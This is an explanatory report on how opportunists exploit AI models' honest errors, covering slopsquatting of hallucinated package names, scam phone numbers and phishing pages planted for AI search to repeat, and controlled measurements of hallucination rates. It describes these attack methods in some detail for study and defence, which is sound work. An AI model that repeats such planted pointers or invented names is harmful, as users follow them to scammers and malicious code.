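# When a Third Party Exploits an AI Model's Honest Mistake

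## What a three-party harm is, and where the pattern came from

A three-party harm is a loss that happens only when an AI model makes an unintended error, a user acts on it, and an opportunist exploits it. The model is nearly always a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. The provider is the company that makes or runs the model, or the product built on it. The opportunist is a stranger who is neither the user nor the provider. In response to an ordinary question, the model may name a piece of software that does not exist, give the wrong login address for a bank, or repeat a scammer's phone number as an airline's. The pattern is older than these models, since people were already making money from mistyped web addresses in 2001.

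### An example and its links

*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon had to rebook a party of six people in their seventies and eighties after Swiss International Air Lines changed one of their flights. The phone number on the tickets no longer worked. The airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her, and she had not moved up after more than an hour. She searched Google, dialled the number it displayed, and reached a man at once. He offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones, and she soon received an email containing a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo. Moments after she signed it, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a merchant with no connection to the airline.

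The chain has four links. The error was the false number Google displayed. The opportunist was the scammer who answered that number and so controlled what the error pointed to. Hannon relied on it when she called and again when she signed. The loss would have been the charge, but American Express had already flagged it as suspicious and refused it. Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for a living, regularly hears from others who have lost thousands of dollars this way, and she finds banks less willing than before to refund them.

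Hannon's account does not make clear whether she read an AI summary or an ordinary search result. Couch-Friedman reports that two Google features, AI Overview (a model-written summary above the usual links) and AI Mode (a fuller question-and-answer version), now present scam numbers as official ones. Hannon's case is a three-party harm in the strict sense only if she read such a summary, though the phone call would have gone the same way in either case.

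### The systems involved

Language models produce false statements as a by-product of how they work. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) explains that they generate text from probabilities, and a likely-sounding continuation may not be true. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or names something that does not exist, such as a research paper nobody wrote. Models state hallucinations as confidently as correct answers, so the wording gives readers no reason to doubt them.

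The hallucinations that a third party can exploit contain a pointer, meaning a name, address or number that a user can follow and that a stranger can get hold of. Most hallucinations, such as a wrong date for a battle, are no use to a thief.

Software packages are one kind of pointer. Programmers install these bundles of reusable code from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Registries hold millions of packages, and almost anyone can upload one under an unclaimed name. Installing a package can run its author's code on the programmer's machine, so a hostile package may do damage before the programmer uses it. Web addresses work in a similar way. Registration companies rent unclaimed domain names, the readable part of a web address, to whoever pays, usually without asking what the name is for. The link between a phone number and a company is even weaker,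 because a caller often has only a web page to connect the two.

How the model's answer reaches the user also matters. A chatbot without a search tool answers from patterns it learned in training. AI search retrieves web pages and has a model write one answer from them, so the model may also go wrong by misreading a good page or relying on a bad one. People seem to check these answers less than they would check a list of links. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, written for older Americans, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a result. An agent is a model that carries out steps itself, such as downloading and running code, so the user may rely on an error without seeing it.

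### What falls outside the definition

Misuse by the user is a different problem. A person who asks a model to write a phishing email gets what they wanted, and the victim never consulted the model. Deliberate deception by the provider is also different. If a company took money to send its users to a bad product, the recommendation would be a policy rather than a mistake.

The definition also excludes attacks that change the model. Someone who tampers with training data so that a model recommends a hostile package has put the wrong answer into the model in advance. Prompt injection is a borderline case, in which an attacker places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The model is unchanged but follows a stranger's command, whereas in a three-party harm it gets a fact wrong. A single hostile web page could attempt both, so the two can be hard to separate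 in an investigation.

In other cases, nobody exploits the error. People who searched Google for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, reportedly found a private phone number at the top of the results. It belonged to the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, and he began to receive voicemails about things like erratic driving on the highway. Mitchell told AARP that the number appeared nowhere else on the internet, and she inferred that Google's AI had made it up. Google replied in general terms that AI Overview was about as accurate as its other established search features, and that with billions of queries a day "there are bound to be some oddities".

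Users relied on the wrong answer. A man lost his peace as a result, and some reports meant for the police presumably went unheard. The case lacks an opportunist, because the third person was a victim of the mistake and gained nothing from it. The press has since reported similar mix-ups. Gizmodo (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report about a software developer in Israel who started getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Windows Central's *I am aghast* describes a game developer whose personal phone Google's AI listed as the main line of a studio he had left more than eight years earlier. If any of these numbers had belonged to a fraudster, the same error would have sent trusting callers to that fraudster.

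### Two forms

Three-party harms come in two forms, and they differ in who acts first.

In the invented-name form, the model makes up a name, and an opportunist who notices claims it. Spracklen and colleagues compare this to a car's navigation system that sometimes directs drivers to an empty field. The detour is harmless until somebody who knows about the fault waits there. In the software case they describe, a model recommends a package that is in no registry, an opportunist publishes a hostile package under that name, and later users who receive the same recommendation install it. People in the trade call this slopsquatting. It works only if the model repeats the invented name, because otherwise no later user would be directed to the hostile package.

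Claiming the name also makes the error harder to detect. Before the claim, a user who follows the model's advice gets an annoying but harmless message that no such package exists. Afterwards, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, the model's answer would pass the simplest test for a hallucination, which is to check it against the registry's list. The answer is still wrong, because the package is not the helpful tool the model described.

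In the planted-falsehood form, the opportunist first publishes something untrue, and the model then repeats it. This is search poisoning, which works on search services with or without AI. Couch-Friedman describes scammers who break into the websites of universities, charities and museums and leave documents there with fake customer-service numbers. *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI* (Prada, 2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse a romance scammer of flooding the web with false claims that Google's AI later repeated as fact, in a $1.3 million fraud. If the allegation is true, the AI answer made the scammer seem trustworthy.

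It is debatable whether a planted error is still benign. Someone wanted the user to be misled, worked to make it happen, and got the output they wanted, which looks more like a successful attack than a slip. On the other hand, nobody has altered the model. It summarises the pages it retrieves, as usual, and it makes the same kind of mistake when nobody is trying to deceive it. AI Overview once told people to use glue to keep cheese on pizza, and a model that mistakes satire for fact can make the same mistake with a scam.

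In their replies, the companies lean towards treating it as ordinary error. In September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reported that three Israeli security researchers had built a system to detect planted phone numbers and found them aimed at customers of 374 brands. When the researchers reported this, Google classed misleading AI output as "out of scope" for its security flaw rewards programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

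"Benign" therefore accurately describes the model and the provider's intentions, but it is misleading about how the error came about. The word also fits less well once the provider has received a documented report of planted numbers. The provider doesn't intend the next case, but it can hardly be surprised by it. How much that should matter is a question for negligence law.

The two forms are still worth studying together. In both, the user gets a fluent answer with a pointer that leads to a stranger, and can seldom tell from the answer where the pointer came from. Mitchell could infer that the Salem number was invented only because it appeared nowhere else online, and few callers could make that check. The forms can also merge. An opportunist who has claimed an invented package name can publish convincing documentation for it, which a search service may then retrieve as evidence that the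 package is genuine.

### Precursors without AI

On the early web, the mistake being exploited was a user's typo. Typosquatting means registering a name that people reach by mistyping another one. In 2001 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against John Zuccarini, who had registered more than 5,500 web addresses that misspelled or rearranged legitimate ones, including 15 variations on the address of a children's cartoon channel. Visitors got a burst of advertising windows that they struggled to close. Advertisers paid for this exposure, and the FTC estimated his income at $800,000 to $1 million a year. Others had already sued him or taken him to arbitration at least 63 times in two years. He lost 53 of those cases and gave up almost 200 names, but continued the scheme. In 2002 the FTC obtained a permanent court order against him, along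 with $1,897,166 of his gains. Each visitor lost only a few minutes to the annoyance, but Zuccarini profited because there were so many visitors.

The mistake doesn't have to be the user's, either. *Bitsquatting*, an academic study, examines an idea that a researcher named Dinaburg presented in 2011. A hardware fault can flip a single bit in the memory that holds a domain name and send a user who typed the correct address to a slightly different one, which somebody can register in advance. This is perhaps the closest parallel to the invented-name form, because the machine produces the wrong name and the opportunist only has to own it.

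Fake support numbers have long appeared in ordinary search results. For *By Hook or by Crook*, Srinivasan, Alam and colleagues (2017) sent 2,600 phrases about technical support to Google, Bing, Yahoo and two obscure search engines every day for eight months across 2016 and 2017. Of the 109,657 distinct result addresses they collected, 54% led to the pages of technical-support scammers, as did 72% of the 14,346 distinct advertisement addresses.

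Those shares overstate what an ordinary searcher would have seen. The team drew its search phrases from the vocabulary of known scam sites, collected up to a hundred results for each query, and chose the two obscure engines because scammers used them. Scams made up about 17.5% of the search results when counted by website instead of by individual address. But all five engines showed some scam pages in the first 25 results, and many of the pages looked like the sites of professional support firms, so only a phone call would have revealed the scam.

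Voice assistants then removed the list of results. In 2019 the Better Business Bureau, an American nonprofit, warned people not to let Alexa, Siri or Google Home look up and dial a company's number, according to Good Morning America's *Beware of asking your smart device to look up a phone number*. One woman who wanted to change her seat on a flight reached a scammer who tried to get $400 from her in prepaid gift cards. Four years later, the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Amplifies BBB Warning About Using Smartphones* (2023) repeated the warning and explained that the assistant picks the fake number because it is at the top of the search results. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found what looked like impostor numbers for Delta and for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, high on Google's ordinary results page, and they were still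 there a day after she reported them. She also cites a man who lost $100,000 to a false Coinbase support line.

The woman with the seat and Marcia Hannon encountered nearly the same trick, seven years apart. AI therefore did not create every harm that comes from a scam number in an AI summary, since some of those callers would have found the same number in a list of links. The difference with AI search may be that it gives users a single, confidently worded answer where they once had several to compare.

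The last precursor, dependency confusion, comes from software, where the opportunist was a researcher with permission. Companies write packages for their own use and keep them in private registries under internal names. Their build tools, which assemble a program from its parts, often check a public registry as well. SLSA (2024), a project that develops security standards for software supply chains, describes how a tool that someone has set up wrongly can look for an internal name in the public registry. Normally it finds nothing and reports an error, but if a stranger has published a package under that name, the tool installs the stranger's code.

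In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that he had got his own code to run inside some of the largest technology companies. He had noticed that code they published mentioned the names of internal packages, and he put harmless packages with those names on public registries. He needed no password and no access to anyone's network. *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021), published on the security company Sophos's Naked Security blog, stresses that he acted under bug-bounty rules or prior agreements, and that his code only sent him a signal to prove it had run. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the open-source foundation's catalogue of such incidents, reports that at least 35 companies were affected and that the rewards came to at least $130,000. It classes the cause as closest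 to "Negligence", referring to how the package tools were configured.

Birsan's disclosure matters here because the opportunist had so little to do: the victims' own machines downloaded his code. SLSA traces dependency confusion and typosquatting to one weakness, which is that many package tools identify a package by its name alone. By 2024 it already listed names that language models hallucinate among those a squatter might claim. Internal packages had a fairly clean fix. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) told companies to reserve a prefix on the public registry and put it before every internal name, so that a misconfigured tool fails with an error instead of silently fetching a stranger's code. This fix depends on a company knowing its own package names, so it can't cover names that a model has yet to invent.

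### Expected loss

The links of the chain multiply. For one particular error over a given period,

expected loss = Q × e × c × r × L

where Q is the number of relevant queries, e the share of answers that contain the error, c the chance that an opportunist controls what the error points to, r the share of users who act on it, and L the average loss per victim. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose that people ask an AI search service for an airline's phone number a million times in a month.

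| Factor | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Q, queries | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 answers |
| e, share with this wrong number | 0.2% | 2,000 wrong answers |
| c, chance that an opportunist holds the number | 5% | 100 exposed users, on average |
| r, share who call and pay | 10% | 10 victims, on average |
| L, loss per victim | $900 | $9,000 |

The $9,000 is an average. In nineteen cases out of twenty, nobody harmful has the number and nothing is lost, but in the twentieth an opportunist has it and the loss is $180,000.

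If any of these factors is zero, there is no harm. In Salem, e was above zero and people did call, but c was zero. If every user checked the number against a ticket or a bill, r would be zero. American Express brought L to zero for Hannon after every other step had occurred. A model's error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. An error in one answer out of a hundred costs nothing if no opportunist holds its target, but an error in one answer out of ten thousand costs $9,000 if an opportunist certainly does and the other invented values stay the same.

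The factors are not independent. In the invented-name form, opportunists have every reason to claim the names that models repeat most, so c tends to be high where e is high. In the planted-falsehood form, they hold the phone number before they publish it, so c is already one and they work on raising e. Total loss is the sum of the products for each error, and multiplying averages can badly misstate it when the factors are related. For example, if two errors each have a million relevant queries, one appears in 0.19% of answers and the other in 0.01%, and an opportunist controls only the more common one, the trap reaches 1,900 users. Multiplying the two million queries by the averages (an error rate of 0.1% and a one-in-two chance of control) would give 1,000, a little over half the true figure.

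## Controlled tests: how often models recommend software packages that do not exist

In the formula for expected loss, e is the share of answers that contain one particular error. For software packages, researchers approximate e by asking a model thousands of programming questions and counting the recommended packages that are not in any registry. Large tests in 2024 and 2026 both found that roughly one in twenty package mentions by commercial models referred to a package that did not exist. These figures depend a good deal on what the researchers chose to count, and they are less useful to an opportunist than how often the same invented name recurs.

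### How a test works

To get a large and varied set of prompts, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) used two sources in *We Have a Package for You!*. About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help, so they reflect what people actually ask. For the rest, the team took the registry descriptions of popular packages and had a model rewrite each one as a request for code. These requests cover more obscure subjects, and each has at least one correct answer, the package it came from.

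Import lines in code don't reliably show which packages a model is recommending, because they name modules, and a module's name need not match the name of the package that supplies it. Python programmers install scikit-learn, for example, but write "import sklearn" in their code. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import lines. They collected names from install commands that models included unprompted, but these appeared in only about 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its own code needed and which packages would help with the original problem. This imitates a programmer who runs the code, gets an error about a missing package and goes back to the model for help.

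A program looks up each name in a complete list of the registry's packages and counts it as invented if it is missing. This check misses invented names that somebody had already registered, so Spracklen and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound.

The researchers must also decide whether to measure the rate per mention or per answer. The rate per mention is the share of all recommended package names that do not exist. The rate per answer is the share of answers with at least one such name. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, listing ten packages in each of ten answers and one package in each of the others. If half the names in each long list are invented and all the rest are real, the rate is 26% per mention (50 of 190) but 10% per answer.

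*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.9% of the packages one small model recommended did not exist. The average rate per prompt, which gives long lists no more weight than short ones, was 30.0%.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, 14 in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. The models produced 576,000 code samples and 2.23 million package mentions. Of these mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) matched no package in the registries as of January 2024. These included 205,474 distinct invented names.

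Commercial models recommended nonexistent packages at an average rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The only commercial models tested were three versions of OpenAI's GPT. GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. A small version of Meta's CodeLlama did worst, at 26% and 36%. The average rate was higher in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%).

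An invented package name is most dangerous in an install command, because a user who copies the command immediately downloads whatever a stranger has published under that name. In the Python test, 52 of GPT-4 Turbo's 1,381 install commands named a package that did not exist, as did 182 of the 1,127 from the small CodeLlama model.

The measured rate depends heavily on the method. An earlier blog post by the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05% in Python for models of the same names. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check how each one counted before concluding that models have improved or got worse.

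The team also found that only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within one or two characters of a real package name, the usual range for typosquatting, while 48.6% were six or more characters away. Only 133 of the 76,489 names belonged to packages that the registry had deleted. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended to a Python programmer. Most of these names are therefore not spelling mistakes, and defences that check for names similar to those of popular packages would miss many of them.

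### Why recurrence matters more than the average

Slopsquatting works only if later answers repeat the invented name, and the average rate of invented names does not show whether they do. Two models might each invent a package in 5% of their answers to a common question. If one produces a new name every time, whoever registers one of those names will probably never reach a victim. The other might always produce the same name, so that a single registration matches what one in twenty people who ask are told. In the 2024 test, each invented name appeared only about twice on average, which on its own would make most of them poor targets.

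However, the average hides a sharp split between invented names that recur consistently and those that don't recur at all. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases, never came back in 39%, and came back in some of the runs in the remaining 18%. Someone looking to exploit these mistakes has no use for the names that never recur, but can rely on the ones that recur every time about as much as on a common typo.

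The repetition test covered only four models and one language, Python. The researchers repeated each prompt word for word, but two programmers with the same problem will usually phrase it differently. In the main experiment, they had the models list packages at a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and at 0.01 a model will nearly always answer the same question in the same way. If the researchers also used that setting in the repetition test, it caused some of the recurrence, and users of ordinary chat products would see less of it.

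Invented names recurred much less often across models. For 81% of the distinct names, only one model produced the name, even though the test included several models from the same families. On this evidence, an opportunist who claimed an invented name could usually expect to reach only one model's users.

### The 2026 replication

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces the numbers in the first three and covers 199,840 answers, one for nearly every combination of prompt and model.

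| Model | Invented, Python mentions | Invented, JavaScript mentions | Invented, all mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
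| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The models named nonexistent packages in 3.6–5.0% of package mentions and 2.2–3.4% of answers. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts. Churilov counts any answer without usable code as a refusal, and such answers can hardly name a false package. Among answers with code, GPT-5.4-mini's rate is about 3.1%, in the middle of the group.

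Every model invented package names at a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. The difference is larger when measured per answer. Between 3.9% and 5.9% of answers to Python prompts contained an invented name (about one in 26 to one in 17), compared with about 1% or less for JavaScript.

Churilov concludes that the models of 2026 are level with the best commercial models of 2024. That is true overall, but the results differ by language. In JavaScript, the simple average fell by more than half, from about 6.0% for the three GPT models in 2024 to 2.4% for the five models of 2026. In Python, it got slightly worse, if anything, going from about 4.5% to 5.3%.

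Even this comparison is unreliable, because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov read install commands and import lines and asked the models no follow-up questions. As a result, Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded about three package names for every four answers, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had yielded more than three per code sample in 2024. A model asked to list packages may well invent more of them than one that is just writing code. Reading import lines also introduces errors, which affect Python far more than JavaScript. The safest reading is that the problem has persisted at a similar level across two years of new models, and that the evidence can't support a more precise trend.

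The finding that the gap between commercial and open models has disappeared needs similar caution, because Churilov tested only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is large and among the strongest of its kind. Even that model's identity is uncertain, since DeepSeek's service returned a newer model's label during the test. Small open models, which people can run on their own computers, remain much worse. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them in four languages against registry lists from March 2026 and found that between 16% and 48% of recommended packages did not exist. Several of these models date from 2024 or 2025, but people still use them because they are cheap to run.

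#### The names that all five models invented

In the replication, all five models independently invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42%. This concentration helps an opportunist, who could exploit many of the errors by registering relatively few names. Registering just one of the shared names could also reach customers of four providers.

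This is consistent with the 2024 finding that 81% of distinct invented names each came from only one model. Rare names can make up most of the distinct names even when a few common ones account for a large share of mentions. Overlap between any two models in the 2026 test was still limited. On average, both models in a pair invented 22% of the names that either one invented, and the highest figure was 34%, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

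Churilov suggests two reasons why separate companies' models would arrive at the same wrong name. Their training data overlap, so a tutorial that refers to a package by an informal name may have taught all of them the same mistake. Models may also extend a naming convention beyond the cases where it holds. No one has directly tested either explanation. If either is right, a provider can't solve the problem for the whole industry by retraining its own model.

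It is unclear how many of the 104 names a stranger could register. Four of the JavaScript names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, so no one else can register them. Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, judged the other 12 to be open to registration. Of the 88 shared Python names, 49 (56%) are one character away from the name of a registered package, and registries sometimes refuse names that similar. PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 names on Churilov's earlier list open, but did not say which. The list has since changed, and Churilov does not give a new estimate.

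### Correcting the count

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6–6.1% and 127 shared names. The corrected rates are about a fifth lower for every model, and the reasons for the correction apply to similar studies.

The largest error in the earlier versions was treating the name in an import line as a package name, so correct code that used a real package could count as a hallucination. Version 4 checks these names against a published table that matches about 1,157 common modules to their packages. The table misses rarer cases, so some correct Python code probably still counts as wrong. If the model also gave the name in an install command, it still counts as a hallucination, because the command would fetch whatever package had that exact name.

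The earlier versions also made errors because they used registry lists that predated the models' answers, so packages published in the meantime were counted as invented. In November 2026, Churilov checked each name against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as missing only if every check agreed. If a name existed by then, Churilov used the package's creation date to tell whether it was already there when the model recommended it. A name that was free in April but taken by November was still an invention in April. Churilov also used these records to see which names strangers had registered since.

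For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that had existed at the time, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and one was a variant spelling of a real package. The checks were inconclusive for the other 11.

The count of shared names fell from 127 to 104, but the original figure was wrong. Churilov went back to the stored data and found 139 names, 35 of which then dropped out. Of those, 26 appeared only in correct import lines, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three remained unresolved. Churilov wrote down the rules for the new analysis before checking any live registry and logged 20 later changes to the plan, though the only evidence for those dates is the author's own records.

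Djire and colleagues identify another way to overcount. Programming languages come with a standard library, whose modules need no installation and so aren't listed in package registries. If a model lists one of these modules when asked for useful packages, a simple registry check marks it as invented. In their own tests, this mistake raised the measured rate of invented Python packages under ordinary settings from 24.7% to 32.3%. They argue that it affected earlier studies too. If so, the 2024 Python figures are too high by an unknown amount, and the slight rise in the Python rate since then is larger than it appears. Churilov found no standard-library names among the candidates, so the 2026 rates don't have this problem.

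Tests in Rust, a language popular for operating systems and other low-level software, show how much the reported rate of nonexistent packages can overstate the danger. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) examined code from six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Of 48,494 references to packages, which Rust programmers call crates, 22.2% were not on the list of real ones. But about 45% of those were real modules, often parts of the standard library, that the model had referred to incorrectly. Removing them would leave a rate of around 12%.

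Even the remaining references would not install anything by themselves. Rust downloads a package only after the programmer lists it in a separate file. In Python, an import line for a missing package produces an error, and someone still has to run an install command. A rate based on references in code therefore measures an early step towards harm, not the share of users who would install the package.

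### What predicts a model's rate

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in three programming languages to find which characteristics go with a low rate of recommending nonexistent packages. The rate per prompt ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%. Larger models generally had lower rates, as did models with higher scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Most comparisons between models specially trained for coding and general models showed no statistically significant difference.

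The link with coding ability fits the 2024 results, in which the GPT models had both the best code quality scores and the fewest invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues also found that models using a smaller range of packages made fewer of these errors. That may be part of the explanation, since a model that sticks to well-known packages has fewer chances to guess.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models recommend nonexistent packages less often. Djire and colleagues found that within each of three model families, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Zheng and colleagues found no such effect. In one family they tested six sizes, the largest with 64 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, and the rates were all between 19% and 22%. The results may differ because of what Zheng and colleagues counted. Nearly half of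 the errors they recorded were confusions about Rust's modules, and different models often made the same ones, so a bigger model may not help with that kind of mistake. Size is also a poor guide among the strongest commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov has no explanation for this.

In the 2024 test, models also invented packages about 10% more often when the question concerned a topic that had become popular in the past year, probably because their training data contained little about it. All five models of 2026 made more errors on requests that a model had written from package descriptions than on Stack Overflow questions. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had little effect on the GPT models within the usual range but a large effect beyond it. GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8% at the maximum temperature.

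All of these figures concern natural errors, in which the model introduces the false name in answer to an ordinary question. Krishna and colleagues distinguish these from induced errors, in which the prompt already contains the name. Induced errors are far more common. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models with requests to use packages that did not exist. The models usually caught a misspelling of a real package, but they wrote code for fictional, correctly spelled names 94% of the time. Larger models did only modestly better. The largest, with 671 billion parameters, complied with all 22 requests for invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

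Judging by these rates, a programmer who picks up an invented name from one model and asks another how to use it will probably get confident instructions, including an install command, instead of a warning. The rates don't measure how often models invent names in the first place, so the 94% should not be compared with Churilov's 5%.

### Limits of the evidence

The 2026 replication reused prompts that had been public since January 2025. Some of the models may have seen these prompts in training, along with discussion of the errors they provoke, which would make the measured rates too low. Churilov did not write new prompts to check for this. A better study would use new prompts as well as the old ones, which are needed for the comparison with 2024.

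Refusals also make the results less certain. GPT-5.4-mini produced no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and those it did answer may have been easier or harder than the rest. It ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and the two Claude models ran without extended thinking. Nobody has shown whether more reasoning would reduce these errors or by how much.

The models are also no longer current, and some were not the strongest available even in April. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as released by the time of Churilov's test. Claude Opus 5 followed in July, GPT-6 Sol in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. None of the tests of natural errors described above includes any of these six models. Coding ability has risen quickly over this period, which would suggest lower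 rates given the association that Krishna and colleagues found. But rates barely changed between 2024 and early 2026, so we can't assume that newer models have lower ones.

Finally, the tests used models without tools, whereas much programming now goes through agents. An agent can search a registry before it recommends a package, and it can try something else if an installation fails. Spracklen and colleagues accept that such systems make fewer of these errors, but they argue that across tens of millions of coding requests a day, even a rate of a fraction of a percent would mean tens of thousands of invented packages. But an agent may also run the install command before anyone has read the package's name. The rates from controlled tests may therefore overstate or understate the risk with agents.

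## Controlled tests: wrong web addresses, code repositories and agent add-ons

In tests, models have made the same kind of mistake with login addresses, links cited as sources, the owners of code repositories, and skills (add-on files that give an agent instructions or tools) as they do with package names. The error rates range from about 3% to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from what each test asked for and what it counted.

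### Login addresses

In July 2025 Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down phishing sites (fake pages that collect people's passwords), published *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail, technology and utilities. They used plain questions, including one in which the user had lost a bookmark and wanted the brand's login page.

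Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (the full names of individual sites) belonging to 97 domains. Netcraft's headline figure is that the brands did not control 34% of the hostnames, but its breakdown is by domain. Of the 97 domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses. A parked domain already has an owner but no real site, so a stranger could have registered only some of the 28, and Netcraft does not say how many.

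The test found openings that an opportunist could exploit, but by this count, none of the 97 domains yet hosted a live phishing page.

The 34% counts each domain once, however often the models gave it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's further conclusion that over a third of users could end up on a site that doesn't belong to the brand. Suppose a model answers the same question about a bank 20 times, giving the right address 18 times and two different wrong ones once each. Two thirds of the distinct domains would be wrong, but only a tenth of the answers. The share of users who would have received a wrong address could be well below 34%, or above it if the models gave wrong domains more often than right ones.

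The sample is small too. Even if the 97 domains were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is now an old model, and Netcraft doesn't say whether it could search the web during the test. Netcraft also sells monitoring and takedown services, which its report recommends as the solution. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (2026) covers 913 brands, but it uses prompts designed to exploit known weaknesses in models, so it can't show how often models answer plain questions incorrectly.

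### The Wells Fargo answer

Netcraft's report also describes an answer from Perplexity, an AI search service. When someone asked it for the Wells Fargo login address because a bookmark wasn't working, the top link led to a free Google Sites page that imitated the bank, and the real site was further down.

This was a single observation, and Netcraft does not report that anyone lost money. The error also differs from GPT-4.1's, whose wrong addresses mostly led to no active site. Here, somebody had already built the fake page and Perplexity passed it on, so this is an example of the planted-falsehood form. Netcraft attributes the fake page's high position to AI and not to search-engine manipulation, but gives no evidence of how Perplexity chose it.

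Some press accounts merge the two findings. Cyber Security News' *AI Tools Direct Users Phishing Sites* attributes the one-third figure to GPT-4.1 and Perplexity together. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) gives the 34% figure and then describes the Wells Fargo page, which it attributes only to "an LLM". Readers could easily believe two things that Netcraft did not report: that GPT-4.1 sent testers to a phishing site, or that a third of Perplexity's login links are wrong.

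The difference also affects which fix would work. In SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*, which reports the findings separately, Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace suggests making models take every address from a source instead of generating it. That would deal with invented domains, but it might not have kept out the Wells Fargo page, which existed and could be found by a search.

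### Cited links and scam addresses in code

In a larger test, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the links that models give as evidence for their answers opened (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). They looked for dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as a real page that had since gone offline. Otherwise, they counted it as invented.

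Ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. The highest rate came from Google's deep research agent, which searches in several steps and writes long reports with more than a hundred links each. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%. The two agents together had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems, but Google's agent alone accounts for that gap.

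All the dead links from four of the OpenAI systems were to pages that had never existed, which suggests that these systems sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them from search results. A link from a system with a search feature may therefore not have come from a search.

An opportunist may be able to exploit only a few of these links. If a model invents a page on a real journal's website, only the journal can put anything there. A stranger can use an invented link only if its domain is available to register, and the rates from Rao and colleagues include both kinds of link. The archive is also incomplete, so some real pages that it missed will have counted as invented.

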